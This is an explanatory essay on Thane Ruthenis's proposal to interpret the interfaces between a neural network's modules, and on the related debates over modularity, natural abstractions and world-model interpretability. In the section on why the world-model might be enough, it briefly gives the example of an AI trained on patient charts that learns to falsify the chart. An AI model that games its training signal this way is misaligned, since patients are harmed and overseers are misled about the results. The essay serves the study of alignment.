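# Thane Ruthenis's case for interpreting the internal interfaces of neural networks

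## What did Ruthenis propose?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how. At the end of 2022, researchers in the field mostly worked by hand, finding one meaningful pattern inside a network and working out what it stood for before going on to the next. On 29 December of that year, Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems have in common), proposed starting with the interfaces between a network's parts. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, posted on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, Ruthenis (2022) argued that a trained network must consist of specialised parts, that these parts exchange messages in consistent formats, and that decoding such a format would explain far more of the network than the same effort spent elsewhere.

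The post is short and reports no experiments. Ruthenis argues from an analogy with computer programs and from reasoning about what communication requires.

### The trouble with one feature at a time

A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Developers of generative AI set the conditions under which a system develops, but they don't design the mechanisms that emerge. Anyone who wants to know how such a system works has to start from its weights and activations.

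Researchers search the numbers for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for one property or concept, and it often involves several neurons (the network's individual units). *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons allow three such pairs, and ten thousand allow about fifty million, so a network can hold many more concepts than it has neurons, too many for people to map them all. One response was to have smaller AI systems do the mapping, which had some early success.

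Ruthenis responded by looking for a way to reduce the number of things researchers had to work out. He thought that interpreting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work, by hand and feature by feature "would obviously be a hopeless task." Researchers could instead build general-purpose tools that automatically discover a network's large-scale structure, or find a part of the network where understanding one thing means understanding many others.

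### Three sets of unknown programs

To illustrate that second possibility, Ruthenis imagines an engineer who receives the source code of several unknown programs and must work out exactly what each one does. Ruthenis varies how the programs came about.

In the first scenario, the code is in a known language such as Python. The engineer reads it, takes notes and runs parts of it. This may be slow, but the engineer knows how to proceed.

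In the second, a random process has perturbed machine code until it happened to behave, from the outside, just like a useful program written by an intelligent author. Ruthenis calls this a nightmare, though not an impossible one. He thinks that even such code must contain parts that a person can understand separately. But each program has a completely different structure. Untangling one teaches the engineer a little about how structure tends to look in general, but otherwise the engineer has to start over with the next.

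The third set of programs is written in a language that nobody knows. The engineer does best to reverse-engineer the language before studying the programs. That may be as hard as untangling a whole program from the second scenario, but afterward every program in the set is about as easy to understand as one written in Python.

From the first program in a consistent language, known or unknown, the engineer learns rules that still hold in the next, such as what a loop looks like or how one function hands a value to another. With random code, the engineer mostly learns facts about that one program, which don't help with the next. The post gives no formula for this difference, but it can be estimated. Let C be the number of days it takes to untangle one random program, or to decode the unknown language, and let c be the much smaller number of days it takes to read one program in a language the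 engineer already knows. Then n random programs take roughly n × C days, while n programs in the unknown language take C + n × c. If C is 100 and c is 2, ten random programs take about 1,000 days, and ten programs in the unknown language take 120. The method saves time only when there is more than one program to read and the language stays consistent.

Ruthenis thinks interpretability as a whole resembles the second scenario, with each network as one of the programs. But he thinks one problem within interpretability, understanding the information passed between a network's own parts, resembles the third.

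### The thesis and its two reasons

Ruthenis argues that "internal interfaces are the most important interpretability targets." An internal interface is the channel through which one module of a network passes information to another. A module is a part of the network that does a specialised job and that a researcher can understand largely apart from the rest. He bases this thesis on the argument that modules which work together will settle on a data format, a set of stable rules for building and reading the messages they exchange. He illustrates this with an imagined customer who orders sculptures from an artist, where an order is useless unless it means the same thing each time.

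In the analogy, knowledge of the language carries over from one program to another, whereas knowledge of an interface's format carries over from one message to another within the same network. The argument about customers and artists does not settle whether a format decoded in one network would help with another, because a pair of modules in each network could strictly use a fixed format and the two formats could have nothing in common.

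The post also doesn't specify where in a real network the messages travel. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, the obvious candidate is the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever an early layer contributes to a later one passes through it. But many pairs of modules could write to this vector, each using conventions that no other pair can read. A researcher who had found the channel would then still have most of the decoding to do.

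Ruthenis gives two reasons for putting interfaces first. The first is efficiency, since someone who understands a format can understand everything it can express, including messages nobody has looked at yet. Suppose one module sends another messages about objects, with the kind of object in one part of the message and its colour in another. With 1,000 kinds of object and 50 colours, a catalogue of every combination needs 50,000 entries. Someone who has worked out the format needs only 1,050 entries and the rule for combining them, and can read "purple giraffe" the first time it comes up. Ruthenis also expects a message to be easier to interpret than an arbitrary feature, because all the messages share one high-level structure. Both advantages depend on the format being as regular as he supposes. If the second module handles a purple giraffe as a special case with its own code, the catalogue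 needs an extra entry for it.

The other reason is that interfaces should be easier to edit. Changing a network's weights to get one effect and no others is notoriously difficult. According to Ruthenis, a feature often causes only part of the effect researchers attribute to it, or has consequences they did not expect. An interface exists only to carry information from one component to another, so changing that information should change what the receiving component does and little else.

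Researchers can test this without changing the weights by using activation patching, in which they replace an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run and observe what changes. If Ruthenis is right, swapping a message on an interface should make the receiving module behave as though it had received the other run's message, while the rest of the computation carries on undisturbed. Ruthenis expects this but cites no case of it. The effect would also be harder to see on an interface that many modules read. If ten modules use a message, replacing it might change what all ten do, which would suit a researcher who wanted to correct a belief everywhere but be awkward for one who wanted to alter a single behaviour.

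### What the natural abstraction hypothesis is doing here

All of this assumes that networks have modules. In his opening summary, Ruthenis supports this assumption by saying that all software has modules and that the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) would predict them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. It holds that the world lends itself to certain high-level summaries, so many different minds will learn the same concepts. A tree, for example, contains an astronomical number of moving molecules, but almost none of that detail affects someone standing across the road. Only a short summary reaches them: where the tree is, how tall it is, what species it is and whether it is in leaf. A bird looking for a perch or a robot steering round the trunk needs much the same summary, and if the hypothesis is right, each will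 end up with something close to the human concept "tree".

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of cognitive systems will learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim, but said the tools to test it did not yet exist.

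There is some suggestive evidence for natural abstractions. In the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022), Wentworth pointed out that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, although the number of possible ways to sort images into apples and everything else is astronomical. They must already have some notion of what sort of thing a word is likely to mean. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) repeats Wentworth's example of image-generating networks, which have learned a recognisable concept of a tree. The paper describes the wider evidence from neural networks as mixed, because different networks often learn similar features but also learn some that no other network shares.

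In this post, Ruthenis uses the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) only to support the claim that modules exist. He does so in the summary and in the second scenario, where he gives "something like" the NAH as his reason for expecting separable parts even in randomly generated code. He does not conclude from it that every interface is a natural abstraction, or that the messages on an interface must correspond to human concepts. A network could have well-separated modules that strictly follow a format, and the format's vocabulary could still be completely alien to humans.

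Even the limited use needs an extra step, because a world full of trees and cars does not by itself imply a network with a module for trees and a module for cars. When Filan asked how abstraction and modularity were related, Wentworth answered that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, whereas modularity is about the inside of a system that some selection process has shaped. He wanted to keep them distinct so that one could make "a non-trivial claim" connecting them, namely that selection will shape the inside of a system to mirror the natural abstractions outside it. Ruthenis's follow-up of 14 January 2023, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Ruthenis, 2023), also separates the two lines of argument, presenting the hypothesis as one case for expecting readable structure and the argument from interfaces as "a different case".

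### What he wanted researchers to do

Interpreting interfaces requires finding the modules first, and Ruthenis put this at the top of his research priorities, along with understanding what modularity is. Wentworth told Filan that researchers lacked the right language for modularity. They usually treat a network as a graph and measure whether its connections cluster, when they need to know how much information flows between the parts.

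Ruthenis singled out a project on this question by Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq, which began at the AI Safety Camp in 2022 with Wentworth as mentor. The team described it in McDougall (2022), *Selection Theorems: Modularity*. They tried to reproduce a well-known 2005 result in which Kashtan and Alon evolved tiny networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel "retina". When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the original networks reportedly developed a separate module for each side. The team's networks were tangled whether the goal alternated or stayed fixed. They had simplified parts of the original procedure, and evolved networks of fewer than twenty nodes are very different from a language model. Still, eight months before Ruthenis wrote that networks must consist of modules, the team he recommended could not reliably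 produce modules in a setting that a leading theory had identified as favourable to them.

He also recommended work on selection theorems, which are results about the internal structures that training, natural selection or a similar process will favour. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, wanted such theorems to describe an agent's high-level components, the inputs and outputs that pass between them, and how these are embedded in the underlying physical system. The second item is very nearly Ruthenis's question, but the existing theorems did not yet answer it. The coherence theorems, Wentworth's main example, show that any strategy which no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximising expected utility, meaning that the agent behaves as if it had a probability for each outcome and a number for how much it wants that outcome. An agent can behave this way without having any component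 that stores the probabilities or the numbers, and Wentworth listed as an open question whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture.

Designers can also build the modules in from the start. Ruthenis pointed to an older paper in which researchers trained a world-model (the part of a system that stores its concepts and its knowledge of its environment) separately, then trained a much simpler controller to act using it. He thought that doing the same for AGI-level models would be incredibly valuable, but far from easy. The designers would know where the boundary between the modules is, though they would still have to decode what crosses it. Ruthenis kept pursuing the idea of a separate world-model, and by September 2025 it was his main project. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) sets out a plan to build one in a symbolic language that people can read from the start, because,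 he argues, nobody has the "key" for deciphering neural networks.

His last suggestion, which he posed as an open question, was that developers might encourage a network to give its modules a common internal structure, so that researchers could understand them all together. Ruthenis expects to find interfaces between a world-model, a planner and a set of "shards", learned heuristics that each become active in particular contexts and push towards particular actions. Shards would have to receive information and send signals, but training doesn't require any two of them to work alike internally. Even if researchers decoded every interface in the network, its shards would still be a heap of programs, as in the second scenario.

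Because one format covers so many messages, Ruthenis thought interfaces might let researchers understand large parts of an AGI using only the ad hoc manual methods of 2022. But he wrote, "I wouldn't actually place my hopes on this alternative," because the manual work could hardly begin until the AGI existed, and by then it would probably be too late. He kept decoding by hand as a fallback in case nobody managed to build general-purpose tools for discovering structure.

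## Why would modules settle on a common format?

Ruthenis's argument for data formats starts from a general case rather than from neural networks. Two parties can each do something the other can't, and they have to cooperate. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* they are a Customer, who can supply any resource from a certain set, and an Artist, who can turn resources into any sculpture from another set.

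### The Customer and the Artist

The Customer wants a particular sculpture and has to send a message that distinguishes it from all the others the Artist could make. The Artist has to reply with a message that identifies the necessary resources. So there must be an interface between them, which Ruthenis describes as a channel on which every message uniquely identifies an action for the receiver to take.

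The receiver also needs what Ruthenis calls an interpreter, a procedure that maps each message to an available action. If there are only a few sculptures, a numbered list will do. The Customer sends "1" and the Artist looks up sculpture 1. Both have to keep using the same list, because if "1" means a horse this week and a bishop next week, the Customer will get the wrong sculpture.

A list becomes unwieldy once there are a great many sculptures. A message can instead specify a sculpture's parts and properties one at a time, such as the number of people in it, each person's height and the expression on each face. The messages then have a data format, in which "Expression on person 1: type 3" has to mean the same thing in every order.

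Suppose every sculpture has five attributes, with ten options for each. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 possible sculptures, and a numbered list needs an entry for every one. A composed format needs only 5 × 10 = 50 entries and a rule for combining them.

A composed format makes the interpreter smaller and lets it be learned from fewer examples, although the messages stay the same length. Numbering 100,000 sculptures takes five digits, and so does choosing one of ten options for each of five attributes. But an artist with a numbered list has to learn the meaning of each number separately, while with a composed format, ten well-chosen orders could include all 50 options, since each order contains five of them. The artist might need more orders to work out which digit controls which attribute, but far fewer than 100,000. Networks also learn from a limited number of examples, and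 modules that compose their messages could handle combinations that never appeared in training. Ruthenis doesn't make this argument explicitly, but it is probably the best reason to expect formats that are regular as well as stable.

### How far the argument goes

Ruthenis is more confident about networks than about his sculpture example. He writes that "we might see this modularity reflected in the messages" in the case of the Customer and the Artist, but says of two modules in a network that "they'll arrive at some consistent data formats."

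Some consistency is to be expected, because the receiving module's weights no longer change once training ends, so it responds to the same input in the same way every time. But a module with a numbered list of 100,000 entries would do that too. And if the receiver has other sources of information, a message can mean different things on different occasions without causing errors. Suppose the Customer and the Artist can both see a calendar, and "1" means a horse on weekdays and a bishop at weekends. An outsider who reads only the messages will misunderstand them, even though the Customer and the Artist always understand each other.

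Decoding should take little computation as long as the receiving module can interpret a combination of attributes from its parts, but it takes more wherever the module has to treat a combination as a special case.

Even a perfectly composed format can be unreadable to people. Suppose the sender's last step and the receiver's first step are both multiplications by a matrix, with nothing in between. If the sender's output is multiplied by another invertible matrix, and the receiver undoes this by multiplying by the inverse, the messages change and each number in them may mix all five attributes, but the network's outputs stay the same. Training that rewards only the outputs therefore doesn't favor the version with one number per attribute. A researcher would have to discover the mixing before reading any messages. In this case the mixing is the same for every message, so once someone had found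 it, they would still get the saving Ruthenis hopes for.

The number of modules using an interface also matters. Two modules with a private channel only have to be compatible with each other, so their conventions can be idiosyncratic. One commenter on Ruthenis's post considered a case where modules A and B already communicate and a third module, C, needs to communicate with B. The commenter thought it would be easier for C to learn a protocol close to A's than for B to learn a new one, and expected modules to share protocols as long as the subjects they communicate about aren't too different.

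This seems right but incomplete. If B can already interpret A's messages, reusing that protocol requires changes only in C, whereas a new one requires matching changes in both B and C. The advantage grows with the number of modules. With a separate format for every pair, ten senders and ten receivers would need 100 formats, when one common format might be enough. But training adjusts all of a network's modules at once, so there may never be a time when A and B have a settled protocol and C has none.

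### An objection from a database

None of this applies unless the network has separate modules. Ruthenis thought it must, because all software does. The LessWrong user qbolec doubted this, having spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, MySQL's storage engine. In a comment that appears in *All of qbolec's Comments + Replies*, qbolec wrote that a huge piece of software could work without clear module boundaries, and that we should expect this by default.

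The example was the function row_search_mvcc(), which has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. MySQL runs it in the inner loop of almost every query that reads data, so it is probably quite correct, and for twenty years it has been under pressure to run well. qbolec thought it had ended up like this because evolution takes the easiest hack available, usually by reusing an existing variable or some combination of variables that works. qbolec suspected that neural networks do the same, and that a neuron will come to depend on any other neuron that supplies useful information unless the designers rule out the connection.

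Erik Jenner, a co-author of *Natural Abstractions*, replied that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole codebase, so the function's existence suggests that the codebase is somewhat modular. The function's comments divide it into five phases. Jenner guessed that these reflect something real about the code, and that random boundaries would be worse in some fairly objective sense. qbolec had also quoted a condition that combines several checks. By Jenner's count it had four to eight terms, which is few in a function with hundreds of variables. In truly non-modular code, many conditions would depend on a large share of the variables in scope. Jenner acknowledged that nobody yet had a good definition for reading a program's natural submodules off its code, and that he and qbolec might mean different things by modularity.

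Jenner is right that a long function can have plenty of structure, but the reply is a better defense of modules than of interfaces. If the code in phase 3 can read any of the hundreds of variables set in phases 1 and 2, a programmer might still be able to describe each phase, but there is no narrow channel between them and no compact format to decode. The short conditions don't prove that there are interfaces either. There are about 331 million ways to choose four variables out of 300, so a program could use a different, randomly chosen four in every condition and have no modules.

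The phases may also exist partly because programmers have to read their code, so they label its stages and split it into files. Nothing in ordinary training requires a network to be readable. But qbolec's appeal to evolution is not decisive. *Modularity*, a LessWrong reference page, notes that biologists have observed modularity at many levels, from protein structure to organ systems. Evolution can evidently produce modules, although there is no universally accepted explanation of why it does, and genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution on a computer, seem to do so less.

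### Keeping only what passes between groups

Another commenter on Ruthenis's post described interfaces in terms of graphs. A neural network is a graph in which each node computes a value and passes it along edges to other nodes. If we sort the nodes into groups and keep only what passes between groups, ignoring how each group computes its outputs, we get a quotient graph, in which each group is a single node.

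Here is a small example, with the full graph on the left and a quotient of it on the right:

```
a ──┐
    ├──> e ──┐               {a, b, e} ── e ──┐
b ──┘        │                                │
             ├──> g ──> h                     ├──> {g, h}
c ──┐        │                                │
    ├──> f ──┘               {c, d, f} ── f ──┘
d ──┘
```

Only two of the full graph's seven edges cross from one group to another. The quotient shows that the last group depends on the four inputs only through e and f, but it doesn't show how the network computes e from a and b.

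Other groupings are less useful. With {a, c}, {b, d}, {e, f} and {g, h}, six of the seven edges cross between groups. Putting a and g together without e creates a loop between groups, because a feeds e and e feeds g. Putting all the nodes in one group leaves no crossing edges and no information about the network's structure. A common mathematical definition, given on LessWrong, avoids this single group by favoring groups with more internal edges than chance would produce. But it only counts edges, whereas Wentworth wanted to measure the flow of information.

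Jenner had drawn a related distinction a few weeks before Ruthenis's post. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (Jenner, 2022) compares two ways of simplifying a network to a chapter of a book, which gives part of the text exactly, and a summary, which covers the whole book but not its exact wording. Jenner thought most interpretability research was closer to the chapter. For instance, researchers had worked out in detail how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies the indirect object of a sentence, which explained the model's behaviour on a very specific set of inputs. Finding a network's modules is closer to writing the summary, and Jenner expected it to help with the detailed work too, because it is much easier to work out what a group of neurons does if you suspect that those neurons belong to a module for searching through options.

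The commenter who proposed the quotient graph thought interfaces would exist at several levels, just as programs have helper functions inside methods and methods inside modules. A data format might then be a high-level interface made up of several lower-level ones, though the commenter called this "pure guesswork."

The same comment contains a more ambitious conjecture about two requirements for good modules. Researchers usually want sparse interfaces, where comparatively little passes between modules. For people to understand the resulting description, what does pass must also be close to something they can state briefly in human concepts. The commenter suggested that some versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) should make these requirements the same, and that formalising this would be a good milestone.

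This makes some sense, because if only a little information can pass from one part of a network to another, it should be the information that matters elsewhere. The NAH predicts that for much of the physical world this will be a summary close to a human concept. But that prediction is about the message's content, and the mixing matrix shows that the same content can be encoded in many ways. A sparse interface could carry a tree's distance and height as two numbers, each a mixture of both. Readable interfaces also don't have to be sparse. Two modules might pass a whole photograph between them, which people could recognise at once even though it contains a million numbers. The conjecture therefore needs a further assumption about encoding.

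### When does a summary match the computation?

Jenner took up the wider problem on 2 February 2023 in a post also called *Research Agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations*. It lists Ruthenis's argument among related work and treats the division of a network into modules as a prototypical example of abstraction, but allows for other kinds. The post centres on a test of whether a simplified description still matches the computation it describes as that computation runs. It contains no theorems or experiments.

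Call the full state of a computation s, and let T be the rule that takes it one step forward. An abstraction A throws away part of the state. For A to be a good description, there must be some simpler rule, B, that works on what is left and satisfies

A(T(s)) = B(A(s)) for every state s.

In other words, computing and then abstracting must give the same answer as abstracting and then computing. Suppose a machine adds 3 to a number at every step. An abstraction that keeps only the last digit meets this condition. For example, the machine takes 48 to 51, which ends in 1, and adding 3 to the last digit of 48 gives 11, which also ends in 1. Keeping only the first digit of a two-digit number doesn't work. The machine takes 41 to 44 but 48 to 51, so a first digit of 4 can stay 4 or become 5, and the first digit alone isn't enough to determine which.

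Two useless abstractions also pass the test. One keeps the entire state, and the other maps every state to the same symbol. Jenner proposed to exclude them by requiring an abstraction to be as small as possible under some measure and to help predict some aspect of the output that people care about. He admitted that these vague requirements hid much of the difficulty.

For interfaces, the test would reveal a hidden side channel. In the example graph, someone who knows e and f can work out g and h. If g also depended directly on a, two runs could agree on e and f but differ on h, so e and f would not be the whole interface. A researcher who edited e and f assuming they were would get unexpected results.

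Jenner named several things the framework did not yet handle. One step of a summary may correspond to many steps of the computation. The test doesn't account for how the computation encodes its information, so it doesn't help with the mixing matrix. And real abstractions leak, meaning that they match the computation only approximately. A commenter thought this last problem should be central, because a safety result that helps only when the test holds exactly had about a 20 percent chance of being useful and was probably missing 90 percent of the necessary work. Jenner agreed that nearly every abstraction of a neural network would leak, but thought it reasonable to study the exact case first as long as the lessons carried over. For future testing, he had in mind writing a program, compiling it into a transformer with a tool called Tracr, and checking whether a method could recover the program's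 abstractions.

### Counting the settings that would work

Jenner's condition applies to a finished computation and doesn't explain why training would produce one interface rather than another. *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* is a separate attempt to explain this. It borrows from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves by finding the overall state that the largest number of arrangements of its molecules would produce.

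The model has two electronic components in series, trained together by a process like machine learning. The pair has to act as a digital identity function. When a voltage near logical 0 goes in, a voltage near logical 0 must come out, and likewise for 1. The three interfaces are the input, the point between the components, and the output. Each has one set of acceptable voltages for 0 and another for 1. At the input, for example, 0 to 1.2 volts might count as 0, and 3.5 to 5 volts as 1.

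Training directly constrains the first component's input and the second component's output. Between them, the components can use any code they both follow. In one odd but workable example from the post, voltages below 0.5 or above 4.6 stand for 0, and those between 2.6 and 3.8 stand for 1. The first component has to turn every input below 1.2 volts into something below 0.5 or above 4.6, and every input above 3.5 volts into something between 2.6 and 3.8. The second has to turn these back into acceptable outputs.

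Once all three interfaces are fixed, the components no longer constrain each other. Any parameters that suit the first component will work with any that suit the second. If N₁ settings of the first component satisfy its two neighbouring interfaces, and N₂ settings of the second satisfy its own two, then N₁ × N₂ settings of the whole system work. In logarithms this becomes a sum, with one term for each component:

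log N = log N₁ + log N₂.

The post's "educated guess" is that training will probably arrive at interfaces that bring this total close to its maximum. Suppose one code for the middle interface allows 1,000 settings of the first component and 200 of the second, while another allows 50,000 and 2. The first code allows 200,000 combinations and the other only 100,000, even though the other allows fifty times as many settings of the first component. The two counts trade off because a wider range of acceptable voltages in the middle allows more settings of the component that produces them, but fewer of the component that has to accept them all.

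If the guess is right, it strengthens the case for composed formats. An interpreter with 50 entries has far fewer things to get right than one with 100,000, so it should leave many more parameters free to vary. But counting gives no reason to expect a readable format, because every format with one number per attribute has endless mixed versions that work equally well.

A commenter objected that real training tasks are usually not compatible with many parameter settings. Unless the task is very easy for the size of the network, training will eventually use up nearly all the spare capacity, because a network can always use more to predict text slightly better or, at worst, to memorise more of the training data. Another commenter pointed out that a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units must have at least 500! (500 × 499 × ... × 1) successful settings. But these settings differ only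 in the order of the units and exist whatever the network has learned, so they can't help anyone identify what it has learned.

The objection weakens the original guess, but it doesn't clearly count against regular formats. When capacity is scarce, a 50-entry interpreter is useful because it takes up little of it. Training a network to remove the last bit of error can also favor adding special cases and reusing whatever signals are available, much as qbolec found in the database code.

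The objector suggested counting separately for each input instead of averaging over all the training data. Most inputs don't require a language model to know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so on those inputs the parameters that store this fact can vary without affecting the output. By recording which parameters are free to vary on which inputs, researchers might find where a network stores its skills and facts, even if almost no parameters are free to vary across all the training data.

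## Which interfaces matter most, and what does the natural abstraction hypothesis add?

A network's interfaces depend on its modules, so Ruthenis began with the modules he expected to find. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* he thought there were good arguments for a world-model, a set of shards and a planner. The planner, which he calls "general-purpose search", uses the world-model to find ways of reaching a goal. Two shards can push for actions that rule each other out, so he also expected some mechanism for coordinating them. These parts give seven interfaces:

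| Interface | What it carries | Would the messages share a format? |
|---|---|---|
| World-model to shards | The context that activates each shard | No. Each shard learns its own way of reading the part it needs |
| Shards to coordination mechanism | How strongly each shard is pushing | Yes. One mechanism has to weigh them all |
| Coordination mechanism to planner | A summary of shard activity | Probably. The planner develops later and plugs into an existing summary |
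| World-model to planner | Any concept or fact the planner needs | Yes. Drawing on this knowledge is the planner's main job |
| Planner to world-model | New concepts, new heuristics and other changes | Yes. The changes have to fit what is already there |
| Planner to planner | Earlier plans and thoughts | Yes, but perhaps in a much more difficult format |
| World to agent | Everything the agent knows about its environment | Yes, throughout the world-model |

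Ruthenis comments directly on the format in the first row and the last two. He expected plans to have a consistent format because the planner has to read its earlier plans, but he thought it might write most of them straight into the world-model, in which case they would have no separate format. The other answers follow from his general argument that modules that work together settle on a consistent format. The exception in the first row makes sense because shards need different information, and neither of two shards benefits if the other gets its information in the same way. For example, a shard that makes a robot brake needs to know whether something is in the way, while a shard that sends it to recharge needs to know the battery level.

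The list of interfaces is open to doubt. One commenter, after paying attention to their own walking, suspected that there was no separate coordination mechanism. The first shard might write a prediction of the body's next movement into the world-model, and a second shard that tried to write a different one would trigger the same alarm as a surprising observation. Another suggestion in the comments was that many shards might be programs stored in the world-model, which a general-purpose module runs when needed. If either idea is right, there are fewer interfaces and the world-model's format matters more.

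Ruthenis thought that decoding any of the seven interfaces would give researchers a lot of control. They might identify particular shards, fake or suppress their activity, or read the AI's plans. He was most excited about the world-to-agent and planner-to-world-model interfaces, because together they would let researchers find anything in the world-model and change it. He wrote that this might "solve the entire alignment problem on the spot", meaning the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want it to. He thought the planner's messages to itself were also extremely valuable, but perhaps much harder to decode.

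The planner's write access matters because an advanced AI would need to reorganise its knowledge as it runs. Ruthenis therefore expected the AI's world-model to have built-in operations for adding a concept, merging two concepts or fetching everything connected to a concept. Researchers who reverse-engineered these operations could use them too. He also expected knowledge the AI acquired while running to have much the same format as knowledge from training, because the same planner and shards have to read both.

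### The world-model as an interface

Ruthenis's main step is to treat the world-model as an interface as well as a module, because it sits between the world and the parts of the agent that decide what to do. A camera supplies millions of brightness values, but a planner has to reason about roads, people and promises, and it learns about them only through the world-model. Ruthenis concludes that if interfaces have consistent formats, the world-model must have a consistent format "in its entirety".

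This is a stronger conclusion than the example of the Customer and the Artist can support. Those two can adjust to each other until they share a code, but the world doesn't adjust to the network. A camera's pixels always arrive in the same layout, but that doesn't determine whether the network stores "tree" and "Tuesday" in the same format. The pressure for a common format has to come from the modules that read the world-model.

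Ruthenis seems to have changed his mind about which modules these are. In December he expected each shard to read the world-model in its own way. In the January sequel, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he listed shards among the modules that must be able to access any concept, and gave this as a reason for consistent formatting. The earlier view seems more plausible, and under it the argument for consistent formatting rests mainly on the planner, which may need to combine any concept with any other.

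### Why the world-model might be enough

In the sequel, Ruthenis imagines tools that let researchers read and edit only an AGI's world-model, while its plans, values and shards stay opaque. He argues that this would still be enough for alignment.

People care about things like whether a patient is healthy, but a training signal usually measures something more superficial, such as what the patient's chart says. An AI that learns from the chart may learn to falsify it. If developers could find the concept "healthy patient" in the AI's world-model, they could define its goal in terms of the patient. Ruthenis describes three ways to use such a concept:

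- Developers could fine-tune the existing AI to pursue it.
- They could throw away everything except the world-model and train a new decision-making part on top, so that any bad goals the original AI had formed would go too.
- With a better theory of agency, they could write the planner by hand.

One reader objected that two agents can have the same concepts and very different purposes. Ruthenis agreed, replying that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone a paperclip-maximiser. He wanted to find the right concepts in one system and then build another that cared about them. Another commenter thought the post should have emphasised replacing the decision-making part more, because fine-tuning the original AI seemed much more hopeless.

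All three routes depend on reading the concept correctly. If developers read a concept as "healthy patient" when it really means "patient recorded as healthy", they still have their original problem but are more confident. This is why Ruthenis asks for perfect interpretability of the world-model. He thinks this is realistic because the concepts should be recognisable and share a format, so researchers could decode them all at once.

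Ruthenis was less sure about the world-model's simulation engine, which an AI would use to imagine, say, walking through a dark forest. Most of his arguments apply to the repository of concepts, which he distinguishes from the engine. He thought shards would interfere heavily with the simulations, and researchers might see which concepts were active without being able to follow everything that happened.

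### One world-model or many?

An AI could also have many small world-models, each serving a few shards. Ruthenis gives four reasons to expect a single one.

The first is that planning further ahead brings in more distant causes. An AI can decide what to do in the next second based on what is nearby, but to plan for the next century it has to connect things all over the world.

Ruthenis also claims that domains of knowledge affect one another. An AI that plays chess and argues with people can keep the two skills apart as long as the tasks are separate. But if someone argues with it during a game, the person's moves may reveal how they think, the argument may distract them from the board, and losing may put them in a worse mood for arguing.

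The third reason is central planning. An AI that notices these connections can exploit them, for example by starting an argument to win the game. Nobody can know in advance which facts will matter to a plan, so the planner needs access to all of them.

His last argument comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's account of consciousness, in which the brain pools its information in one place at particular moments. Ruthenis says these are the moments when people are capable of general reasoning.

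The chess example supports less than Ruthenis wants. The chess module could send the conversation module an estimate of how well the game was going, and receive an estimate of how distracted the opponent was. Those two numbers would cover much of the interaction, and everything else in the two modules could stay separate and use different formats. This is the arrangement we would expect from the argument for modules with narrow interfaces. Central planning is a better reason to expect a shared format, because a planner that might need any information from the modules can't rely on a few prearranged numbers. But Dehaene's account concerns brains, and a network trained under other constraints need not work the same way.

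Ruthenis acknowledged that evidence from language models suggested they lacked a unified world-model, since edits to single facts did not spread properly to related ones. He saw three possible explanations: the models had a unified world-model that researchers had failed to see, such a world-model becomes useful only at a higher level of capability, or nothing pushes networks to learn one. He was "pretty sure" that the answer was a mix of the first two. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because researchers who don't find a unified world-model can always conclude that their methods were inadequate or that the networks were not yet capable enough.

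### What a concept keeps and how a network encodes it

Ruthenis relies on two claims about the contents of a world-model. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH), about which information a concept keeps, and the other is the argument from interfaces, about how the network encodes that information.

Wentworth's yearly update *The Plan* (2025) illustrates the difference with a box of gas. Every collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, an observer can predict only what follows from the gas's total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This limit comes from the physics of the gas, so it applies to a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

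So any mind that predicts the gas well has to keep those three quantities. But a network could store them separately or mix them with a matrix, and the natural abstraction hypothesis would be equally true either way.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner criticise Wentworth's results for this reason. The results are all in the language of information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another but not how hard it is to extract. Their extreme example is a one-way permutation. This is a function f that gives every possible message X its own scrambled version f(X), and that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In information-theoretic terms nothing is lost:

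I(X; f(X)) = H(X).

The left side is the mutual information, or how much f(X) reveals about X in principle, and the right side is all the information in X. Yet someone who has f(X) can't read the message. By this measure, two networks could have the same concepts even if nobody could translate between them.

Wentworth replied that he totally agreed. He said encoding had been his main work for the past month and would probably remain so in the near future. More than two years later, the encoding problem was still open. His recent work is on natural latents, summaries that can be recovered from many different parts of a system and account for what those parts have in common. According to *The Plan*, the mathematics establishes a lot about what information has to be passed around but "a lot less about how to represent it." The update describes a second line of research, which would train several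 kinds of network on real-world data and check whether they converge in what they represent and in what format. Wentworth calls this a wide open area.

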